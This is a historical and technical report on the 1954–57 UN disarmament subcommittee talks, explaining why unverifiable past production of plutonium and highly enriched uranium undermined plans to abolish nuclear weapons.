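# Unaccountable fissile stockpiles and the failure of the 1955 nuclear disarmament talks

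## Fissile material, nuclear weapons and what inspectors have to check

Between 1954 and 1957, five governments negotiated in a United Nations subcommittee over how to cut their armed forces and abolish nuclear weapons. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both said that inspectors could no longer establish whether a state had given up all its nuclear weapons. Both countries had been making bomb material for years, and nobody could fully account for what their plants had produced. Within months the United States "reserved" its earlier disarmament positions, neither withdrawing nor reaffirming them, and turned to preventing surprise attack. The talks continued until September 1957 and produced no treaty.

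A state cannot prove that it has declared all the fissile material it ever made. This is the past-production problem, which both governments described. Fissile material here means plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Diplomats in the 1950s called it "fissionable material".

The negotiating body was the Subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission, where the Soviet Union faced four Western members: the United States, Britain, France and Canada. It first met in London from 13 May to 22 June 1954, according to *Security Council*, a digest of UN business in the journal International Organization. A later instalment counts 68 meetings by 7 October 1955, some in London and some at UN headquarters. The United Nations verbatim record of the 157th meeting, in 1957, shows that one delegate proposed a break until 1 October, but the Subcommittee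 never met again.

### Two materials, two kinds of plant

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons, so they behave almost identically in chemical reactions, and an enrichment plant has to separate them by a slight difference in mass. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes enrichment as the main barrier to making weapon uranium.

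Most enrichment plants today spin uranium gas in centrifuges, but those of the 1950s pumped it through porous barriers, which took enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. By convention, uranium is highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, though weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent, as Frieß, Kütt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025*, an appendix to the chapter *World nuclear forces* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A plant's waste typically still contains about 0.2 percent uranium-235, so making weapon-grade uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope takes about five tonnes of natural uranium.

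Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A separate reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, this separation is easier in principle than enrichment, but the fuel is so radioactive that operators must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. Spent fuel also contains little plutonium, about 0.4 percent in heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors according to Frieß and colleagues, so obtaining 8 kilograms requires about two tonnes of fuel.

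Both routes overlap with civil industry. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can be reconfigured to make weapon uranium, and every power reactor produces some plutonium. A weapon designer would not choose the mix of plutonium isotopes found in ordinary power-reactor fuel, but Frieß and colleagues count it as weapon-usable even in a first-generation design. Any system of control over bomb material therefore has to cover the civil nuclear power industry too.

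### How many kilograms make a weapon

The usual yardstick is the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civil nuclear plants. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

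The IAEA's figure is not the minimum amount needed for a bomb, though people often read it that way, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The IAEA's figure determines how often inspectors must visit, and Moore estimates that halving it would roughly double the required inspections, which would strain an agency that is already short of money.

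An account of a state's fissile material gives an upper limit, sometimes a high one, on the number of weapons it could have built, but is little guide to how many it has built. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent analysts, publishes figures for each country's stocks. Its *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022) assumes that an Israeli warhead contains about 5 kilograms of plutonium. On that assumption, the roughly 830 kilograms that Israel's Dimona reactor had made by the end of 2020 would be enough for 150 to 190 warheads. Independent estimates of the actual arsenal are about half that.

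### Why control settles on the material

A ceiling is still useful because the other parts of a weapon give inspectors little to check. A simple design surrounds the fissile core with a layer of high explosive, a reflector, a dense metal shell and a case, all of which a state with a modern arms industry can make or buy. Fissile material, however, takes years and very large plants to produce. The Union of Concerned Scientists treats its scarcity as the main constraint on anyone who wants to build a bomb.

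Fissile material also decays slowly, so closing the plants that make it does not reduce the existing stock. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million years. A piece of plutonium cast in 1950 has since lost about 0.2 percent of its plutonium-239. Britain stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1962 and still has more than 20 tonnes of it.

Fissile material can be turned into a weapon quickly. IAEA planners assume that plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form could become finished weapon components in seven to ten days. Oxides and other pure compounds would take one to three weeks, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has its workshops ready, has practised with dummy parts, and has already built and tested the weapon's non-nuclear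 parts. A newcomer would find these conditions hard to meet, but the United States and the Soviet Union already met them in 1955, so a few hidden tonnes of metal in either country would have amounted to a hidden arsenal.

### Why a finished stock is easy to hide

A reactor or a diffusion plant is a large industrial site with power lines, cooling water and a workforce, but the fissile material it produces takes up very little space by comparison. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint study by American and Soviet scientists, modelled warheads with either a plutonium core weighing 4 kilograms and measuring 10 centimetres across or a uranium core weighing 12 kilograms and measuring 14 centimetres across.

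Both metals are radioactive, but the radiation that reaches a distant instrument is weak. It spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance, and somewhere it sinks into the natural background. In the simplest case in the study, a source that emits S neutrons per second matches a background of b neutrons per square metre per second at a distance of

r = √(S / 4πb).

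The model plutonium warhead emits about 400,000 neutrons per second. At a typical sea-level background of 50 neutrons per square metre per second, its signal equals the background at a distance r of about 25 metres. An inspector can detect the warhead from farther away by counting for longer, because the signal accumulates faster than the random fluctuations in the background. The detection range is up to 40 metres with one minute of counting, and between 40 and 110 metres with an hour, depending on the detector.

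Weapon-grade uranium emits far fewer neutrons than weapon-grade plutonium, about 1.6 per second per kilogram compared with 56,000. The model warhead with a uranium core and a tungsten shell emits some 30 neutrons per second, for which the same formula gives a detection distance of about 20 centimetres from the centre, still inside the weapon. Its gamma rays are hardly stronger. Fetter and colleagues call this design "virtually undetectable", but they devised it as a worst case and doubted that either country had such a warhead in service. If the shell is uranium instead of tungsten, gamma-ray detectors can detect the weapon within a minute from up to 15 metres away.

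All these distances are for unshielded objects, and according to the study, a determined state could probably evade passive detection. X-rays or a beam of neutrons will reveal a core that is shielded or emits little radiation, but the inspector has to bring the equipment to within about 10 metres of it. This works well for checking a missile canister that a treaty partner has presented, but not for searching a country. Most of the material is also highly enriched uranium, which emits less radiation than plutonium and is harder to detect. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for them, compared with about 140 tonnes of plutonium.

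### Three tasks for inspectors

"Inspection" covers three jobs that need quite different evidence, and arguments about whether disarmament is checkable often slide from one to another.

The easiest task for inspectors is monitoring a known plant. They draw up a material balance, which compares the stock implied by the records (what the plant produced, less what it used or lost) with the stock they measure. The gap between the two is called the inventory difference. The IAEA lists several ways an operator could cheat, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another site for the day of the visit, and the slow removal of amounts small enough to pass as measurement error. But because inspectors know where the plant is, they can install cameras, seal containers and return for further checks.

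Finding a secret plant is harder, because the search covers a whole country. Searchers have one advantage, since the plant needs uranium, power and staff for as long as it produces. Such searches sometimes succeed, but late. North Korea revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, and Frieß and colleagues report that the country is believed to operate at least one more. Uncertainty about the plants makes their output uncertain too, and estimates of the country's highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

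Inspectors also have to check material that a state made before inspection began, and they can no longer observe its production. The reactor may have closed, the operators may have retired or died, and the material may be in a vault that looks like any other. An inspector can weigh what the state presents, but to learn whether that is everything, he has to know how much the state once made without inspectors present. Every plant's records contain some error, and over years of production the errors can add up to enough material for many weapons.

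A small American case illustrates how hard such questions are to settle. Investigators have long suspected that about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, or around eleven significant quantities, went from a single privately run fuel plant near Pittsburgh to Israel in or before the mid-1960s. The US government was free to investigate, yet IPFM analysts still describe the matter as an allegation.

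In a state that has placed all its nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The third objective treats secret plants and secret stocks as one category. The agency gave this objective more weight in the 1990s, after inspectors had found undeclared programmes in states whose declared plants were under inspection, and began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It still promises only "credible assurances" and states that absolute assurance is impossible.

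In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union declared that inspectors could not find old fissile material. The rest of this report is about that search. Unlike the inspectors' other two tasks, it grows with each year that plants run unobserved, and it is still largely undone. According to IPFM figures, the world has roughly 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium outside used reactor fuel, of which fewer than 8 tonnes are under international safeguards. The estimate for Russia's weapon stock alone is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way.

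### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Whether 1955 was a point of no return depends on what the phrase means. In arms control, "irreversible" usually describes something desirable. Mayhew and Sokov (2025), in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, trace its practical use to negotiations between the United States and Russia, in which each side wanted assurance that the other would not later undo its reductions. A conference paper from Wilton Park (2023), a British forum for diplomats, cites a more modest definition, "the costs and difficulty of reversal", which the verification institute VERTIC proposed in 2011. The past-production problem may instead make the build-up impossible to undo.

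Fissile material can mostly be destroyed. A plant can dilute highly enriched uranium with natural uranium until it is usable only as reactor fuel, and the United States still does this with part of its stock. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons cannot be erased, and for that reason *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) starts from the general view that disarmament can never be fully irreversible in the technical sense.

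Another claim is that the record of a state's fissile material cannot be recovered, so a state might hand over every kilogram it had and still no one could show that it had done so. The two governments made this claim in 1955. It concerns evidence, so it can become weaker as methods improve or stronger as documents disappear. Physicists have since learned, for example, to estimate a reactor's past output from traces in its structure.

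The phrase may instead mean only that no government will agree to go back. Surplus plutonium is a fair example. The United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of its surplus in May 2025 and offered the material to industry, and Russia formally left the two countries' disposal agreement that October. France has announced that it will turn material from its dismantled warheads into new ones as necessary. No physical obstacle prevented disposal in any of these cases, and a later government could reverse the decision, since threat perceptions and political priorities shift, as Wilton Park notes, "sometimes rapidly and unexpectedly".

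It can be hard to tell from diplomatic records whether a government backed away from disarmament because past production of fissile material could not be verified or because it no longer wanted to disarm. A government that wants to keep its weapons has good reason to stress that nobody could check whether the other side had given up theirs, even though that may be true.

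## Plans for international control while stockpiles were small, 1946 to 1954

In 1946 a search for undeclared fissile material would have been short, because only the United States had made any in quantity. It had been doing so for about two years, chiefly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Over the next eight years governments proposed several plans for abolishing atomic weapons. The Western plans all left the surrender of existing weapons to a late stage, and the plants kept producing fissile material while diplomats argued about the order of the stages.

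### Ownership first, weapons last

The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. A committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, prepared the American position with help from five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium, all the plants that could make dangerous amounts of fissile material, and the material itself. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

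The consultants preferred international ownership because they distrusted inspection. Acheson's committee agreed, writing in its covering letter that it saw little hope for an agency with "merely police-like powers" over national plants. If states could lawfully run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to establish the purpose of each one. Giving the authority the sole right to run them would make any other plant a violation, and so make secret plants easier to recognise. The plan did not address bombs and fissile material that already existed.

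The consultants set no timetable for the transition to international control, but they held that control of raw materials had to come first because the rest of the system depended on it. Governments could negotiate when the United States would hand over its bombs, its fissile material, the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants thought this timing might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. Acheson's committee added that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the international authority began operating.

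That view was reasonable while one country had a small stock, but it became harder to defend once two countries were producing in secret. The consultants did suggest that the authority might need, even in its earliest days, an interim system to record and account for operations in the American production plants. Such a system would have given outsiders a record of American output from nearly the beginning.

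Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (Evatt 1946), a cable home from Australia's external affairs minister, reports the main parts of the speech. Baruch kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. Possessing a bomb illegally would be an offence, as would possessing or separating material suitable for one.

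Baruch also fixed the order of events more firmly. Governments would first have to agree on a control system, put it into effective operation and set the penalties. Bomb manufacture would then stop, and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs under the treaty. Baruch warned that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The authority would spread its plants and stocks around the world so that no single seizure could be decisive.

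### The Soviet demand to ban the weapons first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to "provide for destruction of existing stores" (quoted in a telegram by Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, 1946). The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before any control system existed. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had theirs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

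The Soviet government could have emphasized verification more, since only the United States had a stock of bombs and Moscow would have had to take its word for how many there were. Instead, Soviet delegates sounded as if they opposed all checking, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, one of their scientific advisers, complained about this in October 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Molotov then got Stalin's approval to add international control and inspection to the Soviet proposals.

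A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. Gromyko was speaking forty years afterwards, but his account fits what both governments did.

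On 31 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, calls it "a dead letter by early 1947". The commission continued to develop the plan, and on 4 November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the result by 40 votes to 6 over Soviet opposition. Diplomats came to call it the majority plan.

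The majority plan mainly sought to control mines and plants. The staff study in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), written for the US Congress, describes some of the plan's limits. In any two-year period, the agency could make spot aerial surveys of no more than 5 percent of a country's territory or 2,000 square miles, whichever was larger. Inspectors would need a warrant to enter private property closed to the local public. The plan gave no physical protection to people who reported violations.

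The study described the problem of accounting for past production five years before the two governments did, and warned that it "intensifies as time passes". The staff saw a better chance of banning the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. It was expected to use tritium, a form of hydrogen that has to be made in reactors and half of which decays in about 12 years. If a ban had been agreed in 1950, inspectors would have had little existing tritium to look for, and any hidden stock would have decayed.

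### How fast the stock grew

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Defense Department has since declassified the size of the early US stockpile, and independent historians have estimated the size of the Soviet one.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recalled that in 1946 scientific advisers told the UN commission that the smallest significant violation would be one secret bomb a year, or five in total over any period. The advisers called this threshold arbitrary, but it shows roughly how accurate inspections would have had to be. Five bombs were more than half the American stockpile in 1946, less than 2 percent of it in 1950 and about 0.3 percent in 1954. Because the plans called for countries to give up all their bombs,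 five hidden ones would have mattered a great deal, though they would hardly matter between countries that openly kept hundreds.

In January 1952 Truman announced an expansion of American atomic plants costing five to six billion dollars. By then tests in Nevada had shown that atomic weapons could be used on the battlefield, and the United States was building them into its own forces and those of NATO while its diplomats were offering to abolish them. Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, counts this military adoption as a separate obstacle to control.

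### Disclosure by stages, 1951 and 1952

The UN talks on atomic energy broke off in November 1949, the Soviet delegates walked out of the disarmament commissions in January 1950, and the Korean War began that June. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France returned to the subject, proposing that states begin by progressively disclosing all their armed forces and armaments, including atomic weapons, while international inspectors checked each disclosure. According to a State Department record of talks with the British that year, American officials agreed to present a general outline of disarmament first, but still wanted to start carrying it out with disclosure and verification.

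The General Assembly created a single Disarmament Commission in January 1952, and on 5 April the United States gave it a detailed paper proposing disclosure in five stages, from the least sensitive information to the most, with stocks of atomic weapons last. The practical case for this order was that a government might let inspectors count its barracks before it let them near its bombs, and that both sides could stop if the early checks went badly.

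The order of disclosure was poorly suited to the problem of accounting for past production. Disclosure did not require anyone to stop making fissile material, so the stocks, which mattered most, would have kept growing until inspectors were allowed to see them. The three governments still relied on the majority plan to control atomic energy, unless someone devised a system at least as effective. They had no new way to show that a declared stock was complete.

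Two further Western papers moved closer to actual disarmament. On 28 May 1952 the three governments suggested ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 700,000 to 800,000 each for Britain and France. A French paper of 24 June tied disclosure to disarmament in three stages. Moscow rejected the Western proposals. In January 1952 it had proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control take effect simultaneously, with inspectors allowed to work continuously but not to interfere in a country's domestic affairs.

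The word "simultaneously" obscured much of the disagreement. James Wadsworth, an American delegate, later argued in a speech printed in the records of the UN General Assembly (1954) that a ban and controls could not simply happen at the same time, because a ban is a single act and setting up controls is a long series of acts. Governments had to decide how much of the control system would be working on the day the ban began, but they never agreed.

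### The Oppenheimer Panel

Meanwhile, Acheson, by now secretary of state, had appointed a private group to rethink disarmament. This group, the State Department Panel of Consultants, worked from April 1952 to January 1953 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the 1946 consultants. Its other members were Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research; Allen Dulles of the CIA; and the heads of Dartmouth College and the Carnegie Endowment.

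The panel first tried to stop the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one. The United States planned to test a thermonuclear device that autumn, and the members regarded the test as a point of no return. They proposed postponing it and seeking a mutual ban on such tests. Each country could detect the other's explosions from outside, so the ban would not require inspectors on Soviet soil or knowledge of how much fissile material either side had made. The members also argued on military grounds that hydrogen bombs would let the Soviet Union get more destruction out of its smaller supply of fissile material.

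Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, answered that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that violations could always be detected from outside the country, and expected Moscow to refuse inspectors if they were needed. Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October, and the test went ahead on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded its own thermonuclear device in August 1953.

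In its final report, in January 1953, the panel expected each side to accumulate thousands of weapons. American superiority would then count for little, because the Soviet Union would have "enough" to devastate the United States however many more bombs the Americans built. The panel saw little prospect of an agreement to limit arms, and advised Washington to disengage from the UN disarmament debates, which it thought had become an exchange of slogans. It also wanted the government to tell the public more about the danger and to improve communications with Moscow.

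### Drawing the stock down without counting it

President Eisenhower, who took office that month, was receptive to parts of the report. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed a way to reduce stocks without knowing their size. The governments principally involved would begin at once, and continue, to give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would store the material and put it to peaceful use.

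The agency would only have to weigh what it received. It would not need to conduct searches, audit old production records or establish how much the donor had left. Each kilogram handed over would reduce the material available for bombs, whether or not the donor had told the truth about the rest. Eisenhower presented the plan as a way to start without the suspicions that worldwide inspection would arouse.

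The idea also suited the United States, which had more material. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. But a country's weapon stock would shrink only if it gave away more than it produced, and Eisenhower did not propose that anyone stop producing. Small donations from a fast-growing stock would at best have slowed its growth. Even if the scheme had reduced arsenals, it could not have confirmed their abolition, because donations could not show that a stock had reached zero.

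Before the end of the month Moscow agreed to discuss the proposal, but asked that the talks also cover an unconditional promise not to use atomic weapons. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but its members did not use it to reduce their weapon stocks.

### The Anglo-French memorandum of June 1954

On 11 June 1954 Britain and France gave the new Subcommittee the most complete timetable so far. They proposed comprehensive disarmament, a single staged programme running from conventional cuts to the elimination of nuclear weapons. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, described the timetable to Parliament that month (Hansard, 1954).

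An international control organ would first take up its positions with the staff and equipment it needed. States would then freeze their military manpower at the level of 31 December 1953. In the next phase they would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces, and a ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons would take effect. In the last phase they would make the other half of the cuts and eliminate all nuclear weapons. A later British statement made clear that elimination would begin only after the conventional cuts were complete (Hansard, 1955). Stocks of nuclear material would go to peaceful uses.

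The control organ would decide when each phase began, so in principle it could refuse to open the last phase until it was satisfied that states had declared all their existing material. Lloyd did not explain what would satisfy it. If nothing could, the programme would stop after the production ban, with smaller armies and every existing bomb still in place.

Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour member of Parliament, asked Lloyd whether the government was satisfied that abolishing these weapons was "technically practicable". Lloyd did not answer directly. He agreed that the previous seven years had made enforcement "very much more difficult" than if governments had accepted the Baruch Plan in 1946, but said that Britain stood by its proposals and would write them into a treaty. The American working paper of May 1954 described a control organ with powers over atomic energy but, as Nogee points out,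 did not specify how the organ would enforce a ban. It also did not mention the Baruch Plan, which Nogee takes as a tacit admission that the plan was out of date.

The Soviet delegate rejected the memorandum in London. He refused to discuss its details unless the Western governments first accepted an immediate ban on using nuclear weapons, and said the plan was "designed to justify their use". The charge had some basis, because until the last phase was complete, the memorandum allowed states to use nuclear weapons in accordance with the UN Charter, which permits self-defence.

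On 30 September 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky, who led the Soviet delegation, told the General Assembly that his government would now accept the memorandum as the basis for a treaty. His draft had two stages of six months or a year each. States would make half the conventional cuts in the first stage and the other half in the second, while also completing the ban on nuclear weapons. According to UN General Assembly records, Vyshinsky argued in a debate on 25 October that the Western plan also had only two stages of reduction, since its freeze would not reduce arms.

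Wadsworth acknowledged that Moscow had made one clear concession by accepting that half the conventional cuts could come before any action on nuclear weapons. He was less impressed by the provisions for control. Vyshinsky proposed only a temporary commission without on-site inspection in the first stage, and a permanent control organ in the second. The permanent organ's inspectors would therefore have had at most a year to establish what American plants had produced over a decade and Soviet plants over several years, while the weapons were already being eliminated.

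In late 1954 the Soviet Union and the Western powers were closer to agreement on disarmament than they had been since the war. On 4 November the General Assembly unanimously called for further efforts to reach agreement. By Nogee's account, this was the first disarmament resolution since 1946 that all the great powers voted for. When the Subcommittee resumed work early the next year, the American delegation warned that past production of fissile material could no longer be fully accounted for.

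## Why past production could no longer be accounted for by early 1955

If the Soviet Union had opened every plant and file to inspectors at the start of 1955, they would still have needed to work out how much fissile material the plants had ever made, less what had been used or lost, to check the declared stock. They could only have reconstructed that figure from the records of the government they were checking. Soviet inspectors would have faced the same problem in the United States, where the first large reactor had started in September 1944.

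### Estimating plutonium from a reactor's heat

A reactor's heat output is the best guide to how much plutonium it has made. Fissioning about one gram of uranium-235 releases a megawatt-day of energy, and production reactors of that period made roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. An inspector with a complete power log could estimate a reactor's plutonium production by multiplying its total megawatt-days by that yield.

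Operators calculated a reactor's power from the flow of cooling water and the rise in its temperature. If a flow meter read 3 percent low, the logged power and the plutonium estimate would also be 3 percent low. Hanford's first eight reactors passed their cooling water through once and discharged it, so nobody could measure it again years later.

Inspectors could not reliably estimate a reactor's past output from its design power either. Hanford's B reactor had a design power of 250 megawatts but ran at 2,210 after the upgrades of the 1950s, according to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. Anyone who assumed the design power for those later years would have missed almost nine-tenths of the output. A state could exploit this to hide production by showing inspectors false logs with lower power or longer shutdowns.

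Even an accurate total for a reactor's heat output leaves some doubt about how much plutonium it made. The yield also depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor and where in the core it sat, because neutrons are denser in the middle. Operators can also use neutrons to make other materials, which leaves fewer to make plutonium. Hanford occasionally made tritium, polonium-210 and uranium-233 this way.

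Falsely claiming to have made tritium would have been a particularly good way to hide plutonium. One neutron makes one atom of either substance, but a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom. A state could therefore hide about 80 kilograms of plutonium by claiming to have made one kilogram of tritium instead. *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors*, a study by the contractor Westinghouse Hanford, puts the site's total tritium output at 10.6 kilograms. The same number of neutrons could have made about 850 kilograms of plutonium. Weighing the tritium would not have shown whether a state's claim was true, because tritium decays so quickly.

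Uranium accounts offer a partial check, because reactors cannot make plutonium from fuel they never received. But a tonne of fuel left in a reactor twice as long yields nearly twice as much plutonium, so the tonnage alone sets only a loose limit on plutonium production. A state could also omit a mine or a shipment of ore from its accounts, along with all the fuel made from it.

### Estimating enriched uranium from power and waste

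An inspector who knows how efficient an enrichment plant's barriers were can estimate from its electricity bill how much separation the plant did. The inspector cannot tell from this what the plant produced, because the same amount of separation can yield a little weapon-grade uranium or a much larger amount of reactor fuel.

The better method is to follow the uranium-235. Whatever entered the plant in natural uranium must have left in either the product or the waste. If the product contains 90 percent uranium-235 and the waste contains w percent, then

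product = feed × (0.71 − w) / (90 − w).

The result is very sensitive to w. From 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, a plant whose waste is 0.2 percent uranium-235 makes about 5.7 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. At 0.3 percent, it makes about 4.6 tonnes. An operator who ran the plant at the lower figure but reported the higher one would have 1.1 tonnes of unreported weapon-grade uranium, containing enough uranium-235 for 40 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

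Inspectors could sample the stored waste, an advantage over reactor cooling water. But they would have to trust that the cylinders they sampled represented the whole, and that the state had not removed any. An operator can also feed old waste back through the plant and extract more uranium-235 from it, without any new natural uranium appearing in the accounts. By the end of 1954, foreign inspectors would have had to check the waste from American plants at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth in this way.

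### What to subtract for tests, waste and scrap

After estimating total production, the inspectors would have had to subtract the material no longer in the stockpile. The United States acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 1994, and the Department of Energy's *Plutonium* gives the remaining inventory as 99.5 tonnes. The other 11.9 tonnes was enough for more than 2,000 weapons, and a foreign inspector would have had only American records to show where it went.

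Nuclear tests were one reason past production could not be accounted for. A distant observer can estimate the power of an explosion but cannot tell from it how much fissile material the bomb contained, because much of the material never splits. A state that had exploded 50 devices could hide 50 kilograms by overstating the contents of each by one kilogram. It might also have claimed small tests that never took place. In his 1956 *Statement by the President Reviewing the Government's Policies and Actions*, Eisenhower acknowledged that the United States could be certain of detecting only the largest Soviet explosions.

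Plutonium also sticks to pipes, dissolves in waste tanks and comes off as scrap when workers machine it into weapon parts. Operators recover some of this and discard the rest, often without measuring it well. A false entry for waste is hard to disprove once the waste is buried. Records from the early years are probably the least reliable, because American accounting requirements and measuring techniques improved only gradually. Accountants in the 1990s still found a gap between the recorded stock and the actual stock.

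Forging mining, power, waste and test records that agreed with one another over many years would have been difficult, which would have helped inspectors. Westinghouse Hanford later compared the government's production totals with independent calculations and operating data, and found that they matched consistently. But the company ran the site and had no reason to suspect forgery, whereas in 1955 each side would have been checking records written entirely by its adversary.

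Collecting more records would not have removed the error. If inspectors measure 100 equal batches, each with an independent random error of 5 percent, the errors largely cancel and the total is off by about 0.5 percent. But if every measurement comes from the same scale and the scale reads 5 percent low, the total is also 5 percent low. Deliberate falsification has the same effect as the faulty scale, and a careful state would keep it small enough to be mistaken for a faulty scale.

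### How a constant error hides more bombs

The number of weapons a state could hide within the error is

possible hidden weapons = (fractional error × total production) ÷ material per weapon.

If inspectors can estimate a state's past plutonium production with an error of 5 percent, and each weapon needs 5 kilograms, a state that has made 100 kilograms could hide enough for one bomb. With the same 5 percent error, a state that has made 10 tonnes could hide 500 kilograms, enough for 100 bombs.

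The amount a state could hide depends on everything it ever made, including what it has since used. A state that made 10 tonnes and had 2 tonnes left could still hide 500 kilograms, equal to a quarter of its remaining stock.

The start dates and design powers of the American reactors show roughly how quickly the problem grew. The table assumes that every reactor at Hanford and Savannah River, the second production site, ran at its design power from the month it started and made 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. It counts each Savannah River reactor at 500 megawatts, though, which is slightly above design power. The last column shows how accurate inspectors would have had to be to limit the possible hidden weapons to five, the number that the UN commission's scientific advisers treated in 1946 as the smallest significant violation.

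| End of year | Plutonium made (tonnes) | Hidden weapons at 5% error | Hidden weapons at 10% error | Error that would hide five weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.75 | 8 | 15 | 3.3% |
| 1950 | 1.7 | 17 | 33 | 1.5% |
| 1954 | 4.4 | 44 | 88 | 0.6% |

These figures are calculated from design data and differ from actual production. The 1947 figure is probably too high, since operators shut reactors down for refuelling and repairs, and the 1954 figure may be too low if upgrades had already raised the power. The table also omits highly enriched uranium, which American plants made in much larger quantities. The overall pattern does not depend on these details. Between 1947 and 1954, inspectors would have had to become nearly six times as accurate just to keep the uncertainty at five bombs.

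The growth was also speeding up. Hanford started two more reactors in January and April 1955, each designed for 1,800 megawatts. Together they could make about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, more than the first three reactors could have made in four years. A 5 percent error in estimating their output alone could have hidden enough plutonium for about 12 weapons a year.

### How many hidden bombs would matter

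Neither the 5 percent nor the 10 percent figure was measured. The closest thing to an expert estimate from the period comes from the Oppenheimer Panel, which questioned several unnamed experts at its June meeting. According to the minutes, enclosed with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952), it was "not impossible" that an inspection after the event could be accurate to within perhaps 10 percent, which would still leave room for concealment. The panel drew no conclusions from the discussion, so the 10 percent is best read as an informed guess.

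Western governments worried mainly about the Soviet stock, which was much smaller than the American one. If the Soviet Union had about 150 warheads in 1954, as historians now estimate, an error of 5 to 10 percent would have amounted to 8 to 15 warheads.

Participants in the June meeting were fairly relaxed about a dozen undetected bombs. They recalled that five years earlier even four or five would have seemed to rule out disarmament, because people then expected two or three bombs to decide a war. According to the minutes, no responsible American military leader thought so by 1952, and a hidden stock in single figures, perhaps even double figures, would be an "enormously destructive" irritant. A state would also have less reason to cheat if cheating could not win a war.

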